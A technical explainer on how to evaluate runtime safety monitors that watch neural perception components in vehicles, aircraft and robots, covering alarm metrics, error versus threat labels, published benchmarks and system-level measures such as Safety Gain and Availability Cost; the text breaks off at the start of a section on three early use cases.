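# How to evaluate runtime safety monitors for AI-enabled systems

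## What is a runtime safety monitor, and what has to be measured about it?

A runtime safety monitor checks an AI component during operation and raises an alarm when the component's output, or the conditions around it, become unreliable. The alarm gives the rest of the system a chance to react before a wrong output does harm. Engineers add monitors to cars, drones, aircraft and robots because nobody can prove in advance that the neural networks that interpret camera images in these machines will work in every situation. This is because the networks learn from examples and have no complete specification.

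Two surveys cover the field. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes the whole process from hazard analysis to evaluation, and includes networks that estimate their own uncertainty. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) includes only separate mechanisms that run beside a network without modifying it. A practical advantage of a separate monitor is that a safety team can build and test it after others have finished the network.

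### One frame, from camera to brake

Ferreira and colleagues use the example of a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians to explain why the AI component itself needs a monitor. The car should stop fully for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser scanner measures the distance to an obstacle but cannot distinguish between the two, and a car that stopped for everything would be nearly useless. Raw pixel values do not help either, because no simple rule can turn them into a collision warning. Only the pedestrian detector supplies the missing information, so the monitor has to check the detector.

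The detector (the monitored component) takes a camera frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. Suppose a person stands half hidden behind a parked van and the detector returns no box for them. The output looks normal because it would be the same if nobody were there. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor for these silent failures. The monitor takes the detector's internal features and a second description of the same image from a general-purpose vision network called DINO, converts each into a list of 64 numbers, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It was trained on images labelled "unsafe" if the detector had missed at least one person and "safe" if it had found them all. A cosine near 1 indicates a safe image, and the monitor raises an alarm when the cosine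 falls below 0.843. If the frame with the van scores 0.6, the monitor raises an alarm and the fallback brakes the vehicle.

The car and the score of 0.6 are illustrations. Zimmermann and colleagues tested their monitor on everyday photographs. The detector found 64.3% of the people across all test images and 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor did not flag. This is an improvement, but the detector still missed about 15 in every 100 people in the unflagged images.

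How the system responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. The system usually switches to a simpler controller that does not depend on the suspect component. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose this approach, called the Simplex architecture, for systems that contain large AI models. A learned controller runs the machine under a monitor, and a verified safe controller takes over if the monitor raises an alarm. Such a controller is hard to build for a camera-based car because it would also need to know where the pedestrians are. Designers therefore tend to hand control to the human driver or trigger an emergency stop. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the handover is hazardous when the driver must react quickly, and that the emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway.

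### What monitors read

The simplest monitors check only the input. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It computes four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and compares them with their distributions in the training images. If any of the four falls in the extreme tail, for instance the outermost 1%, the monitor flags the image. Such checks are good at catching sensor defects, odd lighting and bad weather, but poor at detecting unfamiliar content in a well-exposed image. They would probably miss the person behind the van.

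Other monitors read the network's internal activations. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2019) describes an early example, which stores the activation patterns that the training data produces in the trained network. In operation, the monitor looks for a stored pattern close to the new one. If it finds none, the decision has no support in the training data. Unlike the input alone, activations carry information about how this particular network processed the image. Choosing which layer to monitor is difficult. According to Ferreira and colleagues, different layers and methods do best on different datasets, and the field has no settled guidance on which to use.

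A monitor can also check the component's outputs. The simplest kind rejects low-confidence predictions, but it misses the confident errors that neural networks often make, and it can't flag an object for which the detector returns no box. A consistency check can catch some of these missed objects. One monitor in the survey by Ferreira and colleagues flags objects that appear and disappear in successive video frames, so it would catch the person behind the van if the detector had found that person a moment earlier. If a second sensor is available, a monitor can also compare the component's output with that sensor's data.

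In their overview of sixteen published methods, Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks. Most of the methods target unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, and only three include the component's own wrong or missed predictions among the events they catch.

### Checking behaviour against a formal rule

A monitor of a different kind ignores the network and checks whether the system's behaviour obeys a rule written in a formal language. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a software library that generates such monitors from rules in Signal Temporal Logic, a language for statements about measured quantities over time. One of their examples concerns a request and a grant: whenever the request signal is at least 3, the grant signal must reach at least 3 within 5 time units. In the notation of the logic this is

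G( req ≥ 3 → F[0,5] gnt ≥ 3 )

where G means "at all times" and F[0,5] means "at some time within the next 5 units".

The monitor computes a number for each part of the rule and combines these numbers. For a comparison such as gnt ≥ 3, the number is the value of gnt minus 3. "Not" flips the sign, "or" takes the larger of two numbers, F takes the largest value in its window, and G takes the smallest value over all times. "If a request, then a grant" is the same as "no request, or a grant", so it also takes the larger of two numbers.

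In the library's sample data, the request signal starts at 0, rises to 6 at time 2 and drops back at time 4. The grant signal rises to 6 at time 5 and drops back at time 8. At time 3 the request is 6, so "no request" gets 3 − 6 = −3. The grant reaches 6 within the next 5 time units, which gives 6 − 3 = +3. The result at time 3 is the larger of these two values, +3. Every other time also gives +3, so the smallest result is +3 and the rule holds by a margin of 3. If the grant signal had reached only 1, the result at time 3 would have been the larger of −3 and −2, and the rule would have failed by 2.

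Temporal logicians call this number, the margin by which a rule holds or fails, "robustness". In the rest of the literature on testing monitors, robustness means whether a monitor keeps working when noise, blur or other disturbances alter its inputs.

Anyone testing such rules has to account for late verdicts and for rules that hold only because no request occurred. The verdict comes late because a grant can still arrive until the window closes. RTAMT handles this by rewriting the rule to look backwards (was there a request 5 units ago, and has there been a grant since?), so the verdict comes 5 units after the event. If the request signal peaks at 2 and no grant ever comes, the rule holds with a margin of +1, although the system never had to respond. This is dangerous if the request is "pedestrian within braking distance" and the grant is "brakes applied", because when the detector misses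 the pedestrian, the request never rises and the rule holds.

In their main robot experiment, Yamaguchi and colleagues wrote a collision rule that required the robot to keep its distance from every obstacle, and further rules for perception, planning and control. They checked the collision rule against true positions from a simulator, because the robot's own perception contains errors. When they sabotaged the planner, the robot violated the planning rule before the collision rule, which pointed to the faulty part. A rule-based monitor is only as reliable as the signals it receives, and on a real road no simulator supplies true positions.

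### Where the component is supposed to work, and where it does

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated conditions in which a system is meant to operate, such as road type, weather and speed. An ODD can include conditions that a monitor cannot check. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues wrote an ODD that includes a cone of permitted approach positions and angles, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, clear daylight, and no fog or rain. Their ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the dataset had no information on weather.

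An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the component was trained. It can differ in appearance, as with fog or sensor noise, or in content, as when a pedestrian detector trained on summer images is given images of people in winter clothes (an example from Ferreira and colleagues). The ODD and the training data do not always match. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in their training set, about 64%, lay inside the ODD they had specified, and they discarded the rest before training.

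Neither boundary separates the component's correct outputs from its errors, because a network may handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted three standard out-of-distribution detectors to find images with missed people. On ordinary photographs, these scored an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, against 0.93 for their own monitor. They acknowledge that their monitor was trained on labelled failures and the other three were not, which partly explains the gap. The near-chance scores still suggest that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to these failures. People go undetected in ordinary photographs because they are small, crowded or half hidden, and these conditions do little to make an image unfamiliar.

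### The alarm decision

Each frame has one of four outcomes. When the detector fails, an alarm from the monitor is correct and silence is a miss. When the detector works acceptably, silence is correct and an alarm is a false alarm. These outcomes depend on what the evaluator counts as a failure. Zimmermann and colleagues count an image as a failure if even one person in it goes undetected, and they accept a box that overlaps the true one by half. Dario and colleagues require an overlap of 0.7, so a box with an overlap of 0.6 would be acceptable in the first evaluation but a failure in the second.

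Most monitors produce a score and compare it with a threshold to decide whether to raise an alarm. Usually a score above the threshold triggers the alarm, so lowering the threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. Zimmermann and colleagues use a score where a high value means "safe", so their alarm triggers below the threshold. They set their threshold on separate validation images so that 5% of the images the detector had handled correctly would trigger a false alarm. On video at ten frames a second, that rate would produce one false alarm every two seconds on average, though the alarms would cluster because neighbouring frames look alike. A car that braked at every alarm would be undrivable, so its designers would need a far lower false-alarm rate or a rule that waits for several alarms in a row, which would delay braking.

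### Why testing a monitor differs from testing the component

Every image can be used to test the detector, but only images on which the detector fails can be used to test whether the monitor catches failures. With a good detector these images are rare, and improving the detector leaves even fewer. Rare failures also make overall accuracy misleading. If the detector fails on one frame in a thousand, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate but catches no failures.

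A miss can mean that the car hits someone, while a false alarm means a needless stop, and enough needless stops lead people to ignore or disable the monitor. Counting only misses would favour a monitor that never lets the car move. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) rules out "always brake and stop" as a trivial solution and calls for corrections that interfere as little as possible with the original system, but notes that interference is not straightforward to measure.

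A monitor's test results apply only to the component and domain in which it was tested. Two networks trained on the same data fail on different inputs, so a monitor that works for one may not work for the other. A monitor can also become less effective when the domain changes. At the same threshold, Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor cut the share of undetected people by 56.6% on ordinary photographs but by only 15.6% on images with rain, snow or fog. Ferreira and colleagues cite a benchmark study in which several monitors did poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

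### What has to be measured

Ferreira and colleagues require an evaluation to show that the monitor keeps the system out of dangerous states, leaves it available for use, and fits within its limits of time and hardware. The requirement concerns the whole machine, as Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, had already urged for robots. In practice it breaks down into seven properties:

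- Accuracy is how well the alarms separate the component's failures from its correct operation.
- The effect on system safety is the change in danger, and in useful operation, once alarm and fallback act on the whole machine; Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost are measures of it.
- Robustness is the monitor's ability to keep working when blur, noise, changed physical conditions or deliberate attacks disturb its inputs.
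- Recognition of unreliable conditions is the monitor's ability to raise an alarm when the system leaves its ODD or meets inputs that the component cannot handle.
- Explainability is the degree to which drivers, operators and engineers can understand when to rely on the component and its monitor.
- Scenario coverage is the share of recognised situations, such as those in a regulator's catalogue, that the tests include.
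- Running cost is the time, memory and energy that the monitor uses, including any delay that brings the alarm too late for the fallback to help.

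## How well does the monitor tell failures from correct operation?

To measure a monitor's accuracy, an evaluator runs the monitored component on labelled data, marks each frame as a failure or as correct, and checks which frames the monitor flags. Several metrics summarize the resulting counts in one number, but a monitor can score very well on one of them and still be unusable.

### Metrics at a fixed threshold

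Recall is the share of failures on which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of correctly handled frames on which the monitor raises an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are raised on real failures.

Suppose a pedestrian detector processes 100,000 frames, a little under three hours of video at ten frames a second, and fails on 100 of them. A monitor with 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate catches 95 of the 100 failures. It also raises false alarms on 2% of the 99,900 correct frames, or 1,998 frames. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, so precision is about 4.5%. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

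If the detector instead fails on 10,000 of the 100,000 frames, the same monitor gives 9,500 true alarms and 1,800 false ones, and its precision rises to 84%. Failure rates this high are common in test data. The runway detector that Dario and colleagues monitored, for example, failed on 20% of its ordinary test images. Precision measured on such data is a poor estimate of precision in service, where failures should be much rarer.

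Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so a monitor that raises an alarm on every frame scores 100%. The false-alarm rate and precision don't measure misses. In the example, a monitor that raised only one alarm, a correct one, would have no false alarms and 100% precision, but only 1% recall. None of the three metrics distinguishes between missing a pedestrian in the car's path and missing one on the far pavement, so some evaluators weight each outcome by its hazard.

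### Metrics that cover every threshold

Moving the alarm threshold changes all three figures, so researchers often prefer metrics that depend only on how the monitor ranks the frames. For example, suppose five frames are sorted from the highest monitor score to the lowest, and the component failed on the second and third but was correct on the other three.

AUROC is the share of pairs of one failure and one correct frame in which the failure has the higher score. Here that is four of six pairs, or 0.67. Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision at each failure, going down the ranking. The failures rank second and third, where precision is 1/2 and 2/3, so AP is 0.58. On a large test set, a random ranking gives an AP close to the share of failures.

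Replacing each correct frame with ten correct frames that have the same score leaves AUROC at 0.67 but lowers AP to 0.13, because ten false alarms now come before the first failure. AUROC therefore does not show how many false alarms an operator would face when failures are rare. A monitor can also raise its AUROC by ranking frames well at false-alarm rates that would be unacceptable in a car. AP does reflect how rare failures are, but only at the test set's failure rate, so AP values from datasets with different failure rates are not comparable.

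A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the system rejects more frames, starting with those the monitor gives the lowest confidence. Coverage is the share of frames that remain, and risk is the failure rate among them. In the five-frame example, risk starts at 40%, rises to 50% after the first rejection, then falls to 33% and finally to zero. The average over the five steps, about 0.25, approximates the area under the curve (AURC), and lower is better. The benchmark *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) uses AURC as its main metric, partly because it works with graded errors, whereas AUROC needs a yes-or-no failure label.

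AURC depends on the component's accuracy as well as the monitor's. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble, a group of networks that vote. An ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single network, so its AURC can be lower even if its confidence scores are no better at revealing errors. AURC also averages over all levels of coverage, including those at which the system would be useless because it rejects most of its input.

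*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless recommends AURC for methods that change the component. A method that changes how a classifier trains also changes which images it gets wrong, so it could gain a high AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot. One comparison used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. ConfidNet, a learned confidence score, had a better AUROC than a baseline that averages a classifier's confidence over 50 randomised runs. But the baseline had the better (lower) AURC, 0.067 against 0.073, because the randomisation had also made the classifier more accurate. Monitors that leave the component unchanged avoid this conflict because all their curves start from the same failure rate.

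### Errors or unusual inputs

The metrics above work with any yes-or-no label, and researchers use two kinds. Error labels mark the frames on which the component was wrong, while threat labels mark the frames that the evaluator considers unusual, for example because they contain added fog or an object of an unknown class. Threat labels take less work, because the evaluator creates the unusual images and does not have to check the component's answers. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that testing a correctness monitor may only require checking whether it flags synthetically altered data as out-of-distribution.

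A monitor can pass such a test and still miss many errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They combined three image datasets with nine sets of unusual images each and ran two networks on every combination, which gave 54 scenarios. They then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by raising an alarm on exactly the images labelled as unusual. In the scenarios with new classes, the detector's median recall for the networks' errors was below 93%, so it typically missed more than 7% of errors, all of them on familiar images. Recall was lower still for altered images and for adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail.

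In the same study, six real monitors ranked differently under the two labels. Outside-the-Box, which checks whether a network's activations stay within the ranges seen in training, clearly had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out at recognising unusual images. An evaluator who chose a monitor by its score on threat labels could therefore choose the wrong one.

Threat labels also require a decision about where "unusual" begins. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of their test images, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. Labelling all the brightened images as threats would count an alarm as correct even on the 80% that the network still classified correctly. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, uses error labels and notes that classifiers often get some of even their training images wrong. One of Guérin and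 colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When they left such images out of the data used to build a simple version of the Outside-the-Box monitor, its average recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

In an extreme case from the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the input monitor flagged 99.8% of images with the lightest of three levels of added noise. This is almost perfect when measured against a threat label. But the runway detector had handled 68% of these images correctly, so the alarms had a precision of 32% against an error label, the same as flagging these images at random.

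Threat labels are useful for testing whether a monitor detects a hazardous condition. If the safety argument requires the system to stop operating in fog, the evaluator has to test whether the monitor recognises fog, even if the component still works correctly in it. To test a claim that the monitor catches failures, the evaluator should use the component's actual errors as labels.

### The 2021 benchmark and later comparisons

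*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), an early broad test of published monitors, gave discouraging results. It tested one monitor of each main type. ALOOC checks the input by trying to reconstruct the image as a member of a known class, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. Outside-the-Box checks the activations inside the network. ODIN uses the output, after rescaling the network's confidence to separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

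The monitored component was LeNet, a small, already old network, trained on German traffic signs or on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes. The team built 79 test datasets, each mixing familiar images with one of five kinds of threat: new classes, adversarial attacks, shifts such as snow or rotation, sensor noise, and severe corruption that destroys the image's meaning. They set every threshold using only familiar data, because a developer cannot know in advance which threats will occur.

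Their main metric was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four outcomes. With TP for true alarms, FP for false alarms, FN for misses and TN for correct silence,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect monitor scores 1, a random one 0, and one that is always wrong −1. The monitor in the 100,000-frame example scores 0.21.

When scored on threat labels, the three monitors reached an MCC of only 0.01 to 0.23 on new classes. With Belgian signs as the new classes, ODIN flagged every unfamiliar sign but also 99% of the familiar ones. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, ALOOC scored −0.23 and Outside-the-Box −0.13, both worse than chance. ALOOC did much better on German signs in heavy snow, scoring 0.81, but fell to −0.28 on the same signs in dense fog. Across all the datasets, the team found no statistically significant difference between the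 monitors and concluded that they were no more accurate than a random monitor.

The benchmark also compared the classifier's performance with and without a monitor. On familiar traffic signs, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96. Monitors that cancelled suspect classifications lowered the MCC to between 0.50 and 0.64 because they rejected so many correct answers.

Part of this result comes from the thresholds. MCC measures a monitor's performance at a single threshold, so a monitor with useful scores can look random if its threshold is badly placed. The benchmark team set ODIN's threshold at the lowest confidence the method had produced on the training data. ODIN's inventors had calibrated the method with examples of unfamiliar images, a practice the team considered unrealistic. The team acknowledged that other criteria would have given different results and that it had not tested larger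 networks. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these monitors failed when tuned without knowledge of the threats, but weaker evidence that their scores contained no information.

Later comparisons used larger networks and error labels, and measured monitors against the classifier's own confidence instead of random alarms. Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from several research fields on six image datasets, with altered images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes. The baseline was the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier gives to its preferred answer. No published method beat it across the realistic range of failures. Methods designed for out-of-distribution detection did better only on new classes. With a large network trained on CIFAR-100, a method that measures the distance to the training features had an AURC, where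 lower is better, of 0.219 on new classes, against 0.238 for the baseline. On corrupted images the baseline did better, with 0.069 against 0.083.

The literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) similarly concludes that, in careful evaluations, elaborate alternatives have rarely detected errors better than simple confidence scores. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report an exception. They agree that most detectors based on internal features add nothing to softmax confidence, because they measure how well the classes separate, which the confidence already reflects. But they found useful information in the part of the features that lies outside the main patterns of the training data. Their monitor, CANARY, compares this part with what is typical for the predicted class. It matched or improved on softmax confidence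 in 382 of 385 combinations of network and test condition, and it helped most where the confidence was a poor guide. Because that count includes ties, it is stronger evidence that adding CANARY rarely makes detection worse than that it makes detection much better.

### The 2026 audit of internal features

Driving is a more complex task than image classification. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (September 2026), Advani, Hogale and Kumar examined whether monitors of two driving networks benefit from access to the networks' internal features. The first network, LaneSegNet, maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras. The second, VAD, uses camera images to plan a path of six points over the next three seconds.

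For LaneSegNet, a frame counted as a failure if the average distance between the predicted lanes and their matched true lanes exceeded 0.5 metres. For VAD, the main definition of failure was an average distance of more than 2 metres between the planned points and an expert driver's path.

Their protocol asks three questions in turn:

1. Are errors more likely when the internal features are unusual? The team modelled the distribution of features in the training data, without using any failure labels, and scored new frames by how improbable they were.
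2. Can a monitor trained on labelled failures predict errors from the internal features?
3. Do the internal features improve a strong monitor that does not use them? Here the team compared that monitor with a copy that also received the internal features, using the same frames and the same training procedure.

On LaneSegNet, unusual features indicated errors, with an AUROC of up to 0.729. On VAD, where the definition of failure also included collisions, they were almost useless, scoring 0.500 for the camera features and 0.526 for the features of VAD's overhead view. Internal-feature monitors trained on labelled failures did much better, reaching 0.780 on LaneSegNet and 0.868 on VAD. Many evaluators would report these results as a success and test no further.

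The results were different for the third question. A monitor that read only LaneSegNet's predicted lanes reached an AUROC of 0.825. For VAD, a monitor that read the planned path, the vehicle's state (such as its speed) and the driving command (such as "turn left") reached 0.924. The table gives the AUROC for each definition of failure.

| Failure | Internal features | Outputs (for VAD, also vehicle state and command) | Both |
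|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lane error above 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: average distance from expert path above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: sideways error above 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: final heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: path within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | not given |
| VAD: path touches a road boundary that the expert avoided | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

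Adding the internal features gave no statistically significant gain, since the confidence interval for each difference included zero. For LaneSegNet, AUROC changed by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to +0.008). Combining the two monitors' scores instead of their inputs gave a change of +0.007. A small benefit remains possible, but with 20% of frames rejected, combining the scores lowered the failure rate among the remaining frames only from 32.86% to 32.78%.

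The VAD result may be circular. The failure label measures how far the planned path is from the expert's, and the output monitor receives the planned path as input, so it might have learned which kinds of path tend to differ from an expert's. Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two definitions in the table, which depend on the positions of other road users and on the road's boundaries. The output monitor had access to neither, but it still matched the internal features on clearance and outperformed them on boundary contact, where adding the internal features again brought no resolved gain. This answers much of the objection, but not all of it, because the planned path still enters both labels. The clearance result also shows why AUROC should not be reported alone. The AUROC was 0.703, but the AP was 0.229 when 12.8% of frames were failures, so most alarms would be false at many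 thresholds.

The heading result shows that a monitor can also get a high AUROC by recognising situations where errors are common. Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor given only the driving command reached 0.795. On strongly curved paths, all the monitors were close to chance. Their high overall scores came mainly from distinguishing turns from straight driving, which doesn't help a car that is already turning. An evaluator can check for this by calculating AUROC separately for each type of manoeuvre.

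The team also plotted the failure rate among retained frames, using the VAD failure definition that included collisions. Failures made up 31.4% of all frames. Rejecting the riskiest 20% of frames lowered the rate to 20.0% with the internal-feature monitor, 17.1% with the output monitor and 17.6% with the combined monitor. Even a perfect monitor would have left a rate of 14.2%, because there were more failures than frames it could reject.

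The audit covers two networks and uses small monitors, and a more elaborate monitor might extract more from the internal features. Its LaneSegNet label excludes frames with no matched lane and does not count missing or extra lanes, so it leaves out some of the worst errors. The VAD tests compared planned paths with recorded drives, and the car never acted on its plans. Within those limits, the audit shows that even if internal features predict failures, a monitor may not need them. CANARY's results on image classifiers suggest that internal features can still help in other settings.

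### Baselines to beat

Random alarms are the minimum baseline for a monitor. A monitor that flags a random 20% of frames has a recall of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and its precision equals the failure rate. Published monitors can come close to this baseline. Dario and colleagues' figures for ordinary runway images imply that their input monitor caught 20% of the detector's errors at a false-alarm rate of 19%. Their internal-feature monitor caught the same share at a false-alarm rate of 8%. Without the random baseline, a reader might mistake the input monitor's 20% recall for a modest success.

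The component's own confidence is a much harder baseline to beat and takes almost no extra computation, but evaluators have to compute it properly. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high confidences to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. For one network on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. With 32-bit arithmetic, a new monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 would have seemed better than this baseline when it was actually worse.

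A model's confidence has limits as a monitor, so other monitors may easily outperform it in some conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks. Its confidence on pictures of dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated dogs from trucks.

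Simple output features are another baseline. For LaneSegNet, Advani and colleagues summarised the predicted lanes in 167 numbers, including their confidence, length, curvature and smoothness, and the distances between possible duplicates. For VAD they used only 24 numbers: twelve for the planned path, nine for the vehicle's state and three for the driving command. Whether this baseline outperformed VAD's internal features depended on which of these numbers it included. When the definition of failure included collisions, the internal features scored 0.844, higher than the vehicle's state with the command (0.753) or the planned path with the command (0.815), but lower than all three together (0.900). An evaluator who had tested only one of the weaker combinations would have concluded that the monitor needed access to the network's internals.

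## Does the monitor make the whole system safer?

A correct alarm prevents harm only if the fallback works and has enough time to act. A false alarm may delay a car by a few seconds on an empty road but cause a rear-end collision in traffic. Accuracy metrics don't measure whether the fallback works in time or how much harm a false alarm causes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that detection alone cannot prevent harm. It recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually, because a single sensor or timing fault can defeat several of them at once.

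*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three metrics for a monitor's effect on the whole system: Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024) applied them to monitors of language models, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applied them to monitors of a car's object detector.

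### Safety return and mission return

The framework looks at what happens after each prediction. The component receives an input at time t, the system acts on the output, and the machine and its surroundings pass through a series of states until the episode ends at time T. The evaluator gives every state a safety reward, which is high when nobody is in danger and very low when, say, the car hits a pedestrian. Every state also gets a mission reward for progress on the task. Adding up the future rewards gives two returns for each prediction:

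safety return S = safety reward at t+1 + safety reward at t+2 + … + safety reward at T

mission return M = mission reward at t+1 + mission reward at t+2 + … + mission reward at T

The evaluator works out these returns for the component alone, for the component with its monitor, and for an imaginary perfect component that is always right. The three metrics are averages of differences between them:

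Safety Gain (SG) = average of [ S(monitored) − S(alone) ]

Residual Hazard (RH) = average of [ S(perfect) − S(monitored) ]

Availability Cost (AC) = average of [ M(alone) − M(monitored) ]

In theory the average covers every input in the ODD, weighted by how likely each one is, but in practice it covers a labelled test set. If the safety returns run from 0 to 1, Safety Gain lies between −1 and 1. A negative value means the monitor made the system more dangerous.

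Adding the first two formulas makes S(monitored) cancel:

SG + RH = average of [ S(monitored) − S(alone) + S(perfect) − S(monitored) ] = average of [ S(perfect) − S(alone) ]

The right-hand side is the hazard of the unmonitored component, which does not depend on the monitor. So all monitors tested on the same component, with the same data and the same returns, must have the same sum of Safety Gain and Residual Hazard. A monitor can raise Safety Gain only by lowering Residual Hazard by the same amount.

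### A worked example

The simplest returns are calculated one frame at a time. The safety return is 0 if the component is wrong and the monitor is silent, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the component is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose a detector makes errors on 100 of 1,000 frames. The monitor catches 70 of these errors and raises 90 false alarms. The average safety return is 0.90 for the detector alone, 0.97 with the monitor and 1 for a perfect detector. Safety Gain is therefore 0.07 and Residual Hazard is 0.03. Their sum, 0.10, is the detector's error rate. The 90 false alarms lower the average mission return from 1 to 0.91, so Availability Cost is 0.09.

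With these returns, the framework adds little to ordinary accuracy metrics. Safety Gain divided by the error rate is recall (70%), and Availability Cost divided by the share of correct frames is the false-alarm rate (10%). The framework adds more when the evaluator changes the returns to reflect the errors' consequences.

Suppose that only 10 of the 100 errors could hurt anyone, for instance because the other 90 concern people far from the road, and that the monitor caught 4 of the 10. If only hazardous errors lower the safety return, Safety Gain is 0.004 and Residual Hazard is 0.006, so the monitor removes 40% of the hazard instead of 70%. Only 4 of its 160 alarms now prevent harm, although 70 caught an error of some kind. The other 156 consist of 90 on correct frames and 66 on harmless errors. If those 66 also count as lost operation, Availability Cost rises from 0.090 to 0.156, and the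 monitor stops the car unnecessarily 39 times for each hazardous error it catches.

### The metrics on published monitors

Dario and colleagues used the simple returns to score their runway detector's monitors, individually and in combination. The last two columns of the table show their figures divided by the error rate and by the share of correct images.

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Hazard removed | Correct images rejected |
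|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Aircraft position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Every row sums to 0.202, the detector's error rate, as the identity requires. Using all three monitors removes nearly half the hazard, but random alarms at the same rate would remove about 40%. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors still leave the system with too little availability for safety-critical use.

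Salvi and colleagues tested monitors for an object detector running on driving photographs and, much as in the worked example, scored them twice. They first counted every missed object as an error, then only missed cars in the region directly ahead. Their own monitor, which learns fuzzy rules about weather and lighting, flagged about 3.2% of the images. On the first count, more than half of these alarms were correct, with a Safety Gain of 0.0175 and an Availability Cost of 0.0145. On the second, Safety Gain was zero and Availability Cost was 0.032, because none of the flagged images contained a hazardous miss. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to testing in conditions where the detector was already reliable, which left little hazard to remove. The figures also imply only about 13 hazardous misses in the whole test, so a monitor with some ability to detect them could have flagged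 none by chance.

The identity is also a quick check on reported results. In this comparison, with every missed object counted, the sums for the five monitors should be equal, but they range from 0.396 to 0.475. Two of the sums are 0.414 and two are 0.475. The ratio of these totals is 87%, which is also the share of validation images inside the ODD, so some rows probably use all images as the denominator and others only those inside. The fifth monitor, which raises alarms at random, matches neither total. Small differences between these monitors therefore mean little.

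### Three early use cases

Guerin and colleagues tried the framework on three systems in 2022 and scored each one in two ways. The networks are old and the tests are small, but they still clearly show how much the choice of returns matters.

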